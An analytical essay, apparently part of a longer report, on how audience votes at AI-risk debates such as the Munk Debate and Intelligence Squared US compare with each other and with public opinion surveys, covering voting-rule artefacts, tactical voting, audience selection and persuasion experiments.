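Tone is just as hard to assess. Mitchell called her opponents' concerns ungrounded speculation, while Bengio and Tegmark stayed polite throughout. Von Wendt thought her dismissiveness might have helped LeCun but probably hurt her own reputation. One of his readers thought it helped her reputation, arguing that most audiences respect confidence. Another viewer said Tegmark's repeated requests for probabilities would annoy people who weren't used to them. Because viewers disagreed even about who made a good impression, it is easy to find an explanation based on tone that fits the result.

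Other critics blamed the arguments. On the podcast MLST, Tim Scarfe and David Foster said that Tegmark never gave a credible account of how AI would cause human extinction. Von Wendt thought that Bengio and Tegmark had the stronger case, but that newcomers would find it harder to follow than the familiar point that people have always feared technology. A small loss of support is consistent with either a weak argument or a difficult one.

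Fourth, some people may have changed how they understood the motion without changing their beliefs about AI. The debate's description on the Munk Debates website mentions deepfakes, mass propaganda and the concentration of economic and political power before the possibility of losing control of AI. Someone who read it might have taken "existential threat" to mean a serious danger to society and voted yes. After 90 minutes of argument about human extinction, the same person might have voted no while remaining just as worried about propaganda.

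The word "poses" was ambiguous too. LeCun argued roughly that AI would be no threat because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise the threat so that they would solve it. People could similarly disagree about whether fire threatens a city with a good fire brigade. Two listeners could therefore expect the same future and vote differently. The motion also gave no date, so a listener who came to agree with Mitchell that dangerous AI was a long way off might have voted no, even if they still expected it to be dangerous when it arrived.

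Views on policy may also have affected some votes. All four debaters discussed what governments or companies should do about AI, and Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracted people from harm that AI was already causing. Someone who accepted that argument might have voted against the motion in order to discourage such talk, without deciding whether the threat was real.

Each of these explanations would account for a small fall in support, as would equal persuasion, a difference in who answered the email and, if few enough people replied, chance. A single change of 3 points is not enough to tell them apart, and several could be true at once. Asking voters which argument had influenced them would help, though people aren't always good judges of what changed their minds. To test whether the debate changed how voters understood the motion, the organisers could have asked them beforehand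 and afterwards how likely they thought it was that AI would kill most of humanity this century. If those answers stayed the same while support for the motion fell, the debate had changed what people meant by "existential threat".

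## Comparing votes taken under different rules at other AI debates

Votes from other AI debates could help readers judge the 3-point shift at the Munk Debate. Organisers have published several since 2016, but they asked different audiences different questions and chose winners in different ways.

The fullest record is of a New York debate in March 2016 on the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence", organised by Intelligence Squared US, now called Open to Debate. In the transcript on Open to Debate's website, the moderator, John Donvan, tells the audience to press 1 on a keypad to support the motion, 2 to oppose it or 3 if undecided. The side arguing for the motion won. Support rose from 30 to 59 per cent, while opposition fell from 41 to 30 and the undecided share fell from 29 to 11.

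That is a huge swing, but the motion wasn't about catastrophe. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who argued for it, said he made AI algorithms himself and objected only to the "fantasy life" around them. The Scientific American blog post *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?* described the evening as basically a debate about overselling. A listener could have voted for the motion because AI seemed too weak to do what had been promised, which is nearly the opposite of fearing that it will become too powerful to control.

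Doha Debates, a Qatar Foundation programme, held an event in April 2019 called "AI: Is it worth the risk?", where the philosopher Nick Bostrom mentioned existential risk. The participants did not vote on that question. According to Gulf Times' *Many want say in how AI impacts their lives*, they chose online among four proposals, and 48.63 per cent wanted people to demand a say in how AI shapes their lives. Another 31.69 per cent chose government leaders who understand technology, 15.85 per cent chose learning to code, and the rest chose learning how the Go-playing program AlphaGo works. As few as 183 votes would produce the three percentages, so the decimals don't show that the poll was large. It is also unclear who voted, since Doha Debates (2019) expected mostly local students in the hall and people from around the world online.

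In November 2019, speakers at the Cambridge Union, a student debating society, debated whether AI would do more harm than good. Fortune (2019) reported that IBM's Project Debater software assisted both teams. Any vote taken there would be hard to compare with votes at the other debates, because the software was also a demonstration of AI, and someone impressed by it could have become more hopeful about AI without accepting either team's arguments.

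Votes at debates about AI catastrophe are less well documented. In November 2023 the Soho Forum in New York debated whether AI threatens humanity's survival and needs government action, but neither Soho Forum (2023) nor Reason's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, which accompanies the recording, includes the vote. At a student debate at University College London, a participant asked who thought AI was an existential risk. In *Some thoughts from a University AI Debate*, an organiser recalled that about two-thirds of the students raised their hands, and guessed that fewer than a quarter had read anything on AI safety.

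The most recent debate in the table, organized by the University of British Columbia's Okanagan campus in Kelowna, Canada, on 1 March 2026, was on whether AI will enhance or diminish the human experience. UBC Okanagan News' *Debaters, audience test AI’s influence on the human experience* (2026) gives the opening vote. The table lists results in the order of the options.

| Debate | Question put to voters | Subject | Voters | Options | Result (per cent) | Declared winner |
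|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Squared US, March 2016 | Don't trust the promise of AI | AI in general | People in the hall | For, against, undecided | 30–41–29, then 59–30–11 | For |
| Doha Debates, April 2019 | Which of four responses to AI? | AI in general | Participants, voting online | Four proposals | 48.63–31.69–15.85–3.83, one vote | None |
| Munk Debate, June 2023 | AI research and development poses an existential threat | Catastrophe | People in the hall, later by email | For, against | 67–33, then 64–36 | Against |
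| Soho Forum, November 2023 | AI threatens human survival and government must act | Catastrophe and policy | Hall and livestream | Yes, no, undecided | Not on the event pages | Not on the event pages |
| University College London, student debate | Is AI an existential risk? | Catastrophe | Students in the hall | Raise a hand or don't | About 67 raised a hand, one count | None |
| UBC Okanagan, March 2026 | Will AI enhance or diminish the human experience? | AI in general | People in the hall | Enhance, diminish, uncertain | 40–18–42 at the start | None in the news release |

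### Swings without anyone changing sides

About 40 per cent of the Kelowna audience said AI would enhance the human experience and 18 per cent said it would diminish it, leaving about 42 per cent uncertain. Neither the news release nor the event page, UBC Okanagan's *Modelling civil discourse in a polarized world*, reports a closing vote, but the event page links to a recording that may include one.

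The opening figures alone show how much an "uncertain" option can affect the result. Suppose everyone who began with an opinion kept it, and everyone who was uncertain chose a side during the debate.

| How the uncertain 42 per cent voted at the end | Enhance | Diminish | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "diminish" | 40 (no gain) | 60 (+42) | Diminish, by 42 points |
| 12 "enhance", 30 "diminish" | 52 (+12) | 48 (+30) | Diminish, by 18 points |
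| 29 "enhance", 13 "diminish" | 69 (+29) | 31 (+13) | Enhance, by 16 points |
| All "enhance" | 82 (+42) | 18 (no gain) | Enhance, by 42 points |

Either side could gain 42 points without converting any opponents. In the 29–13 split, the uncertain people divide in the same proportions as the people who had already decided, so "enhance" has 69 per cent of the decided vote at both the start and the end. Its supporters would still win by 16 points, only because they began as the larger group.

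The New York figures could also have arisen without anyone switching sides. If all of the undecided 29 per cent joined the supporters, support would reach exactly 59 per cent, and if 11 per cent of the audience then moved from opposing the motion to undecided, the other two totals would match as well. At least one person probably did switch sides. The reporter who wrote Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence* first voted against the motion, then changed that vote after losing the belief that AI would save the world.

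When a vote has three options, the size of a swing depends on how it is measured. O'Connell's *Winning a Debate* discusses an example in which an audience goes from 20 per cent for, 60 against and 20 undecided to 30, 40 and 30. The supporters gained 10 points, their opponents lost 20, and the gap between them narrowed by 30. For the New York debate, the same three measures give 29, 11 and 40 points. Anyone comparing it with a two-option debate has to use the same measure for both, and it is rarely clear from a headline such as "a 29-point swing" which measure was used.

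A debater writing on Econlib, an economics website, quoted the economist Alex Tabarrok's observation that the undecided share falls a lot in every one of these debates, which he found peculiar if people weigh evidence rationally. Some fall is expected, because hearing two hours of argument should help some people decide. But good arguments on both sides should also make some confident people less sure. If the undecided share almost never rises, many of those who first chose "undecided" may already have had a leaning and thought it polite to wait for the speakers.

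### Starting high and voting against your own side

Choosing the winner by the larger gain, as at the Munk Debate, favours the side that starts with fewer supporters. Some debates start much more unevenly than that one. In a debate described on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, between champions of human and robot arbitrators (private judges who settle commercial disputes), the opening vote was 85 per cent to 15 in favour of the humans. The human side could therefore gain at most 15 points, while the robot side could gain up to 85.

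The debater on Econlib went further, arguing that someone who defends a position nobody holds at the start "cannot lose". That is true only when the audience must vote for or against. If people can also vote undecided, a motion could start with no support, 60 per cent opposed and 40 per cent undecided, and finish with 10 per cent for and 90 per cent against. Its supporters would lose, having gained 10 points to their opponents' 30.

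A supporter can also inflate their side's swing by voting for the other side at the start and for their own at the end. Epstein, who runs the Soho Forum, acknowledges that this can happen. If 200 people vote, one tactical voter adds half a percentage point to their own side's gain and takes half a point off the other side's, so the gap between the gains moves by one point.

One Soho Forum debate, on 8 December, was decided by 2.43 points after someone on the winning side had used a newsletter to propose gaming the vote. Three tactical voters among 200 would have been enough to produce that margin. Epstein found no evidence that any of the newsletter's few readers followed the advice or even attended, but he labelled the result "open to question" on the website. He thinks tactical voters mostly cancel out because both sides have them. Nobody has measured whether they do, and they wouldn't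 if a newsletter reached only one side's supporters.

Epstein's app rejects anyone who votes only once, but this doesn't stop tactical voters, who have to vote twice and look the same in the records as people the debate persuaded. Keeping the scoring rule secret until the opening vote has closed would help more. At the New York debate in 2016, Donvan locked the opening vote just before explaining how the winner would be chosen. Newcomers would have had no reason to vote tactically, but he recognised many regulars in the hall, who presumably knew the rule.

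### The wording on the ballot

The Soho Forum published two versions of its 2023 motion. In one, AI poses a threat to humanity's survival "that must be actively addressed by government". The event's calendar entry, *Susan Schneider vs. Jobst Landgrebe* (2023), omits "by government". Someone who fears extinction but distrusts regulators might support the shorter motion and oppose the longer one. Both versions also combine a forecast with a demand for action, so a vote against either doesn't show which part the voter rejected.

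Negative motions cause simpler mistakes. Donvan warned the New York audience to be careful because the motion had "a negative in it", and he repeated the instructions before the closing vote. An audience member writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) recalled that the wording still caused confusion, and suspected that some people who distrusted AI had voted against the motion by mistake at first and corrected themselves at the end. If 5 per cent of the audience did so, they would account for 5 of the 29 points that the supporters gained and 5 of the 11 that their opponents lost. The motion really was confusing, although the writer had some reason to look for excuses because the institute's director, James Hughes, was on the losing team.

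Open to Debate still words some questions negatively. In November 2026 it asked listeners, "Should We Stop Trusting AI Agents with Our Information?" Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, argued the "yes" side. Listeners who agree with her have to remember to vote yes, even though the passage quoted to represent her includes the words "No, of course you shouldn't trust these fallible systems".

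The question's meaning may have shifted during the Kelowna debate, as it may have at the Munk Debate. Ying Zhu, a marketing professor on the "enhance" side, asked who used Google Maps or unlocked a phone with their face, and told those who liked such apps that AI had already enhanced their lives. Her opponents talked about lonely teenagers and the loss of junior jobs.

Before that debate, the audience also described their feelings about AI in one word, and the most common answer was "scary". This is consistent with 40 per cent choosing "enhance", because people can be frightened of something they expect to benefit from. Hopeful people may also have split their answers among words like "exciting" and "useful", so that "scary" came first with only a small share.

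The Kelowna vote can't be meaningfully compared with the 2023 vote in the same series because the questions were too different. The 2023 debate, held by UBC Okanagan, was about whether to "pause or persist" with AI. The speakers also changed, and the philosopher Madeleine Ransom, who argued for the optimists in 2023, argued for "diminish" in 2026.

Bryson's *Outcome of Grand Debate on AI Ethics* (2018) describes a survey taken before and after a debate. The audience voted with anonymous clickers and saw the results only after voting had closed, so nobody could copy the majority. But Bryson had to reconstruct the detailed wording of the questions from memory.

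### People who miss the closing vote

The woman sitting next to Vice's reporter in New York said she was undecided because she didn't know much about AI, and she was asleep by the end of the debate. If she missed the closing vote, her absence slightly lowered the undecided share even though she hadn't chosen a side.

Larger numbers of people like her could produce a winner. In a hypothetical audience of 1,000 divided as in Kelowna, 400 people vote for "enhance", 180 vote for "diminish" and 420 are uncertain. If nobody changes their mind but half of the uncertain people go home early or don't vote again, the closing vote has 790 voters, of whom 50.6 per cent choose "enhance" and 22.8 per cent "diminish". "Enhance" has gained 10.6 points and "diminish" 4.8, so "enhance" wins by almost 6 points.

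Matching each person's answers from before and after an event prevents this. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) gave identical surveys to attendees before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 that combined a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. They analysed the answers of the 89 people whose surveys they could match. They also asked for a probability instead of a yes or no, which can pick up a change from 20 to 40 per cent that a vote on a motion might miss.

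Kestin and Soares found that, after the event, the median estimate was a 70 per cent chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development goes ahead unimpeded. Of the matched participants, 96 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky, so the audience presumably came because the subject interested them. Those willing to fill in two forms may have been the most interested.

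### Which debates move votes

Two analyses of Intelligence Squared US debates give some idea of the size of a normal swing. In *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US*, Drutman (2016) examined 119 debates across five topics. He excluded undecided voters and compared each side's share of the decided vote before and after the debate. On average, the winning side gained 10.3 points. The median gain was highest for science and technology, at 15.3 points, and lowest for politics, at 7.6.

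On this measure, support in the 2016 AI debate rose from 42 per cent of the decided vote (30 out of 71) to 66 per cent (59 out of 89), a gain of 24 points. That is well above the median for science and technology debates but far below the record Drutman lists, a 46-point swing towards the motion "Men Are Finished".

Drutman suggests that audiences know least about science and technology and have few party loyalties to guide them, so their opinions move more easily. He also found that popular positions tended to lose support and unpopular ones to gain it, especially in technology debates. Popular positions' limited room to gain can't fully explain this, because it would affect every topic, and the pattern was much weaker in debates on economics and politics. If opinions on technology do move this easily, a large swing in an AI debate is weak evidence that the arguments were unusually good.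 The swing may also fade within a week, and no votes are taken after the night of the debate to check.

In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (2016), Zhang, Kumar and colleagues studied which team wins, whereas Drutman compared topics. They used transcripts and results from 108 debates held between September 2006 and September 2015, so the AI debate came too late to be included. In 30 per cent of the 108 debates, the two sides' gains differed by less than 10 points. If 5 per cent of the audience had voted tactically for the same side, they could have reversed any of those results.

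For each debate, the researchers defined a team's talking points as the 20 words that most distinguished its opening statements from the other team's. In the discussion that followed, winning teams took up more of the words that their opponents introduced there, usually to argue with them. In a sample of 50 such words, annotators counted 26 that the other team challenged and 7 that it supported. Winners also seemed to drop their own prepared points a little more than losers did, although the evidence for this was weaker.

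A statistical model based on these patterns picked the winner 63 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent when it used only the most predictive patterns. Predictions based on how many words and turns each team used were no better than guessing. The patterns correlate with winning but may not cause it. For example, a team may challenge more of its opponents' points because those points are easy to challenge.

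The study also tested whether laughter and applause predicted the votes. Both sides got similar reactions to their opening statements, but winners tended to get more laughter in the discussion and more applause for their closing remarks. Counts of laughter and applause predicted the winner 60 per cent of the time, or in about 63 of the 105 debates that didn't end in a tie. Random guessing would get about ten fewer right, so the reactions were only weakly predictive of the vote.

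Applause is an especially rough guide to audience opinion in this series because the moderator manages it. At the AI debate, Donvan told the audience that he would sometimes ask them to "explode into a round of spontaneous applause" for the podcast, and showed them the gesture he would use. He also discouraged booing and hissing, and was comfortable with nothing more negative than a sardonic chuckle, which a transcript would record as laughter or leave out.

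### Online votes and raised flags

Some newer formats replace the hall's vote with an online poll. For its November 2026 debate on AI agents, Open to Debate invited people to vote online after listening and left the poll open until 12 November. It calculates the results of such polls from all the votes cast on Substack, YouTube, social media and its own website. Anyone can vote, perhaps more than once, and nobody checks whether they listened to the debate.

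Pooling votes from different sites can also make opinion seem to change between debates when only each site's share of the votes has changed. Suppose that 60 per cent of YouTube voters and 20 per cent of voters on the organiser's website distrust AI. If 900 votes come from YouTube and 100 from the website, the pooled figure is 56 per cent. If 100 votes come from YouTube and 900 from the website at the next debate, it drops to 24 per cent, although opinion on each site is the same. Separate totals for each site would reveal this.

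The 2016 debate also had an online poll, which went the opposite way from the vote in the hall. Vice reported 57 online votes for the motion and 87 against, or 40 per cent to 60, while the hall finished at 59 to 30. Online viewers may have found the arguments less convincing or been keener on AI to begin with, but a single set of totals can't be used to tell which.

At LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, the audience used flags instead of votes on 6 June 2026. Shapira (2026), host of the show *Doom Debates*, defended three claims against challengers who came up one at a time, starting with "Godlike ASI is coming soon" (ASI means artificial superintelligence). When about half the audience had raised their flags, a producer called for the next challenger.

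The flags only ended a challenger's turn and couldn't remove Shapira, though a clip of that moment would look like an audience voting a speaker down. The first challenger's turn ended in under three minutes, just after he said he didn't expect such a system before 2032 and Shapira replied that 2032 counted as soon. People may have raised their flags because they thought the challenger had lost, because the disagreement had shrunk to the meaning of a word, or because they wanted a turn themselves. The time each challenger lasted is a fair measure of the audience's patience, but nothing in the session measured how many people believed the claim.

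### What organisers need to publish

Two votes are comparable only if an outsider can check the following for both:

- the exact question and options on the voter's screen, with any description of the motion that people read beforehand;
- the number of votes for each option at the start and at the end, as well as the percentages;
- who could vote, how they got in, and how many people voted only once;
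- when each vote opened and closed, and whether voters could see the results or knew the scoring rule before answering;
- how the organisers chose the winner, including what they did with undecided voters.

Even within one series, rounded percentages can make it unclear whether a debate was tied. Donvan said in March 2016 that Intelligence Squared US had only ever had one tie, but Zhang and colleagues removed three ties from a set of debates that ended six months earlier. Perhaps the other two were ties only after rounding. The vote counts would settle this.

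Paired votes would be as useful for these debates as for the Munk Debate, but an undecided option raises the number of totals to publish from four to nine. For the 2016 debate, paired votes would show how many of the new supporters had first opposed the motion. Without them, the number could be anywhere from none to all.

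## Comparing a room with the wider public

Two-thirds of the audience at the Munk Debate in June 2023 agreed before the debate that AI poses an existential threat. To find out whether they were unusually worried, we need a representative survey with the same question, done in the same country at about the same time. Few surveys match on all three, so anyone making the comparison has to allow for the differences and for how people came to be in the audience.

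The date matters especially for events held in 2023. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked American adults six times since 2021 how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life, and its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the results. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38 per cent were more concerned than excited. By the start of August 2023, that share had risen to 52 per cent.

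Yudkowsky's TED talk and the Munk Debate both took place between those two surveys. If concern rose at a steady rate, it was about 46 per cent in the week of the talk and 49 per cent on the night of the debate. But it may have risen suddenly, so a cautious comparison would use the full range of 38 to 52 per cent.

### Who could attend

TED chooses its conference audience. Under its *Registration policies*, people apply to attend, and TED accepts those it judges likely to be "a good addition to the TED community". Someone who can't go may transfer their place only to a person TED approves. The price narrows the audience further. A standard ticket cost $10,000 in 2019, according to Business Insider, and a TED2027 package for members of YPO, a network of company heads, costs $12,500. The price in 2023 was probably similar.

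The Munk Debates are much cheaper and have no such test. Under the 2026 terms in Munk Debates' *Membership*, supporters who pay $99 a year can buy tickets 72 hours before everyone else, which helps when a debate sells out, as the one on AI did. In a sales brochure for potential sponsors, Munk Debates (2025) said that 90 per cent of its audience had a university or graduate degree and 55 per cent had a household income above $100,000. Those figures cover the whole series, not specifically the audience in the hall for the 2023 AI debate. Stockland, in *A Place of Great Debate*, described about 3,000 "self-evidently upscale Torontonians" at an earlier debate on capitalism and wondered whether a different crowd would have responded the same way.

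Income and education distort a vote on AI only if richer or better educated people have different opinions about it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 American adults in March 2026, suggests that they do. Of those with household incomes above $200,000, 52 per cent were very or somewhat excited about AI, compared with 29 per cent of those below $50,000. Concern was about equal, at 76 and 79 per cent. Graduates were more likely than other people to be excited (43 per cent to 31) and to be concerned (86 to 77). TED's ticket price therefore probably favoured people who were excited about AI without keeping out those who were worried.

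A pollster can correct for income and education by weighting, or counting people from under-represented groups more heavily, but not for interest in the subject, because people with no interest stay at home. An AI safety group in Toronto arranged to meet in a pub across the street after the Munk Debate, so some of the audience had presumably made up their minds in advance.

At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied in 2026, 93 per cent of the 89 matched participants agreed beforehand that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 per cent agreed with the same sentence. The two years between the surveys and a difference in age may explain part of the gap, since only 4 of the matched participants were undergraduates. Even so, anyone who used the lecture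 audience to judge opinion at Harvard could have been badly wrong.

### The show of hands at TED2023

On Tuesday 18 April 2023, someone asked the TED audience whether they were excited by AI, and most people raised a hand. Most raised a hand again when asked whether AI scared them. Axios' *The global elite is excited and terrified by AI* (2023) reported both results but gave no count. It also didn't say whether the audience had already heard Yudkowsky, so the show of hands can't be used to judge the effect of his talk.

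If more than half the audience raised a hand each time, some people must have raised it twice. When *e* per cent are excited and *s* per cent are scared, at least *e* + *s* − 100 per cent are both. If each figure is 51 per cent, the overlap could be as small as 2 per cent, but if each is 80 per cent, it is at least 60 per cent.

Pew's respondents must choose one answer: more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The table applies this format and a show of hands to two imaginary rooms of 100 people. The worried room has roughly the proportions Pew found in August 2023, and the excited room reverses them. Everyone in the "equally" group raises a hand for both questions, and so do half of those who lean either way.

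| | Worried room | Excited room |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 52 | 10 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 38 | 38 |
| More excited than concerned | 10 | 52 |
| Hands raised for "excited" | 74 | 95 |
| Hands raised for "scared" | 95 | 74 |

Axios's description of the TED audience could accurately fit both rooms, even though they would give opposite results in Pew's format. We therefore can't tell from the show of hands which way the TED audience leaned. Pew's format also loses information, because someone who is both thrilled and terrified gives the same answer as someone who is slightly excited and slightly worried.

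Two surveys from June 2026 show how much results can differ between question formats. In Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), 1,690 American adults responded to separate statements. Forty-eight per cent agreed that they were excited about the possibilities AI brings to their lives, and 61 per cent agreed that they felt anxious about its rise, so at least 9 per cent agreed with both. A few days later, only 9 per cent of respondents to a Pew Research Center survey said they were more excited than concerned. The two results are compatible, since a person can be excited about AI and still be equally or more concerned. Adding the 37 per cent who told Pew that they felt both equally gives 46 per cent, close to the 48 per cent who told Verasight they were excited.

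Surveys that ask about excitement and concern separately are a fairer comparison for TED. In both Verasight's and Quinnipiac University's surveys, fewer than half of Americans said they were excited (35 per cent in Quinnipiac's). The TED audience was therefore probably more excited than the American public, although these surveys came three years later and not everyone at TED was American. The audience may not have been unusual for its income, since majorities of Quinnipiac's richest group were also excited (52 per cent) and concerned (76 per cent).

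The guests at the private dinner during TED week were much further from public opinion. About half were "only excited" about AI and one was "only concerned". In Quinnipiac's survey, just 18 per cent of people were not concerned about AI, so at most 18 per cent could have been only excited. At least 13 per cent were concerned and not excited at all, and the same share of the roughly 150 guests would be about 20 people.

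Some guests may have been reluctant to look gloomy in front of the others. Leberecht was sitting next to the man who raised his hand, and after the vote he told him, "now I'm only concerned, too."

### The Munk vote and surveys from 2023

A survey taken in Canada three months after the Munk Debate there asked a different question. In Research Co.'s *Canadians Divided on what Artificial Intelligence Will Bring* (2023), 46 per cent of a representative online sample called AI a threat to humanity and 40 per cent called it an opportunity. The opening vote of 67 per cent in the hall was 21 points higher than the share who chose "threat".

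Part of that gap comes from the answer options. The Munk audience had to vote for or against, whereas about 14 per cent of Research Co.'s respondents weren't sure. Leaving out the unsure raises "threat" to 53 per cent (46 out of 86) and cuts the gap to 14 points. The wording also affects the gap. A respondent could call AI a threat to humanity because they fear mass unemployment, without expecting it to kill anyone, or choose "opportunity" because they expect great benefits and still think AI poses an existential threat.

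An American survey from July 2023 came closer to the subject of the debate. YouGov asked 1,001 voters, for the AI Policy Institute, about the sentence on extinction that Kestin and Soares used at Harvard, and 70 per cent agreed with it. That is slightly more than the 67 per cent at the Munk Debate, but the sentence makes a weaker claim than the Munk motion. A voter who put the chance of extinction at 2 per cent could want governments to make it a priority and still reject the motion.

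The Munk audience seems more worried than the public if compared only with the Canadian survey, but typical if compared only with the American one. Neither comparison is conclusive, because neither survey asked people to vote on the motion. Still, large shares of the public in both countries already thought AI was dangerous, so it is hard to argue that the 67 per cent came from a fringe audience.

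### How opinion has moved since 2023

These are among the latest representative surveys of general feelings about AI.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel" more excited or more concerned | More concerned 52, equally 37, more excited 9 |
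| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 US adults | Agree or disagree: "I feel anxious about the rise of AI" | Agree 61 |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 1,397 US adults | "How concerned are you about AI" | Very concerned 38, somewhat 42 |
| Research Co.'s *Half of Canadians Perceive Artificial Intelligence as a Threat* (2025) | National online sample of Canadians | Is AI a threat or an opportunity for humanity? | Threat 50, opportunity 37, not sure 13 |

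On Pew's question, overall concern among Americans was the same in 2026 as in August 2023, at 52 per cent, after dipping to 51 in 2024 and 50 in 2025. But Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that over the same period concern rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64.

Most of the graduates who booed speakers in May 2026 would be under 30. Their complaints about work fit the survey, in which 73 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 per cent in 2024.

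Answers to other questions have changed more. In April 2025, 44 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and by March 2026 that had risen to 55 per cent. The share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 per cent over the same period, so up to 7 points of the 11-point rise could have come from people forming an opinion rather than changing one.

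In Canada, the share calling AI a threat rose by 4 points between 2023 and 2025, but support for slowing its development fell by 6 points to 49 per cent. Support for developing it as quickly as possible rose by 4 points to 24 per cent. Some people may fear AI but doubt anyone can control its development. In the Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians Call for Heavy AI Regulation* (2026), three-quarters of Canadians doubted that any government could keep up with the technology.

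None of the four questions in the table mentions extinction or loss of control. The surveys show widespread unease about AI, much of it about jobs, but they can't show whether more people now believe what Yudkowsky told the TED audience.

### How a recorded audience affects viewers

Experiments with other subjects suggest that the sound of an audience on a recording can change the judgement of people who listen later.

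Axsom, Yates and Chaiken (1987), in *Audience Response as a Heuristic Cue in Persuasion*, had students listen to a recorded speech in favour of probation as an alternative to prison, with either an enthusiastic or an unenthusiastic audience. They also varied the strength of the arguments and how much reason the students had to care about the issue. Students with little reason to care were more persuaded when the audience sounded enthusiastic, while those with more reason to care paid more attention to the arguments. The researchers proposed that people who aren't thinking hard use a shortcut, roughly that if other people approve, the speaker is probably right.

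*Social Influence on Political Judgments* (Fein, Goethals and Kugler, 2007) reports four experiments with American presidential debates. In two of them, some viewers saw a debate intact, some saw it without the candidates' best one-liners, and others saw the one-liners without the audience's reaction. One of the debates was from 1984, when Ronald Reagan, then 73, got a big laugh by promising not to exploit his opponent's "youth and inexperience". In the third experiment, viewers saw what they believed were other participants' reactions on the screen. In the fourth, they watched a live debate beside people the researchers had told how to react. In all four, other people's reactions strongly affected how viewers rated the candidates' performance.

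These results suggest that laughter on the soundtrack makes Harris seem funnier and a standing ovation makes Yudkowsky seem more impressive. They are weaker evidence that either sound makes viewers fear AI. Viewers of the presidential debates judged a performance, and someone can think a speaker did well without accepting the claim. The students in 1987 did judge the claim, but a claim about prison policy is much easier to accept than a prediction that everyone will die. Viewers who take such a prediction seriously have good reason to care about it, and in the 1987 experiment the audience's response had less influence on people who cared about the issue.

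The effect of ambiguous laughter is harder to predict, because viewers have to decide what it means before they can copy it. Viewers who think the TED audience was laughing with Yudkowsky may like him more, while those who hear ridicule may take his warning less seriously. Researchers could test this fairly easily using a version of his talk without the audience sound, provided they asked separately about his performance and about the danger.

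### Experiments with AI risk messages

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe change opinion in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. Participants were more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

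This is evidence against Mitchell's argument at the Munk Debate that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Hoes called the catastrophic scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, and *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that any bias on her part would probably have worked against this result. But the experiments used headlines, which take a few seconds to read, so they can't show how an hour of argument between four scientists affects people's attention.

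People who know the field may be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), researchers randomly assigned AI experts to read different texts about AI safety. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Afterwards the experts were slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to show that the texts had caused it. They generally liked the texts, especially an extract by Stuart Russell, but their approval, like applause, was not a sign that they had changed their minds.

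Kestin and Soares studied the kind of talk this evidence is meant to explain, but without random assignment. About 180 people attended, and 129 filled in the first survey and 113 the second. Soares's talk lasted 13 minutes, and Kestin raised counterarguments in the longer conversation that followed. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 gave a higher probability of extinction or severe disempowerment afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change their answer.

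The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, and the researchers recorded each answer as the midpoint of its range. Once enough people had moved up to put the middle respondent in the next range, the median had to rise by 20 points.

Newcomers seemed to change most. Of the 15 people who said they had heard a little about the arguments before, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and 2 lowered theirs. However, Kestin and Soares asked about earlier knowledge only after the event. Someone who had just heard a persuasive new argument might have concluded that they hadn't known much before, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were.

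The survey also had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without hearing the talk. Some people may have raised their estimates because they could tell what the speaker hoped for, although the survey was anonymous. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the two researchers. The matched answers are good evidence that some attendees gave higher estimates right after the talk, but without a later survey we can't tell whether they still believed those estimates a month later.

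In a better experiment, researchers could randomly assign a representative sample to watch either the public recording of the event or a talk on another subject, then question both groups the same day and again after a month. They could also record what people did in the meantime, because a higher estimate may not lead to action. *From catastrophic to concrete*, a think-tank paper on communicating AI risk, argues that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation and that messages about nearer harms, such as job losses, work better. Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't contradict this, since a headline can raise someone's concern without getting them to join a campaign or write to a politician.

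### View counts and comments

Harris's talk has had over six million views on TED's website, far more people than any survey could reach, but the count doesn't show how many viewers agreed with him. It also depends on how prominently TED and video sites recommend the talk, so comparing view counts for Harris's and Yudkowsky's talks wouldn't show which warning people found more convincing.

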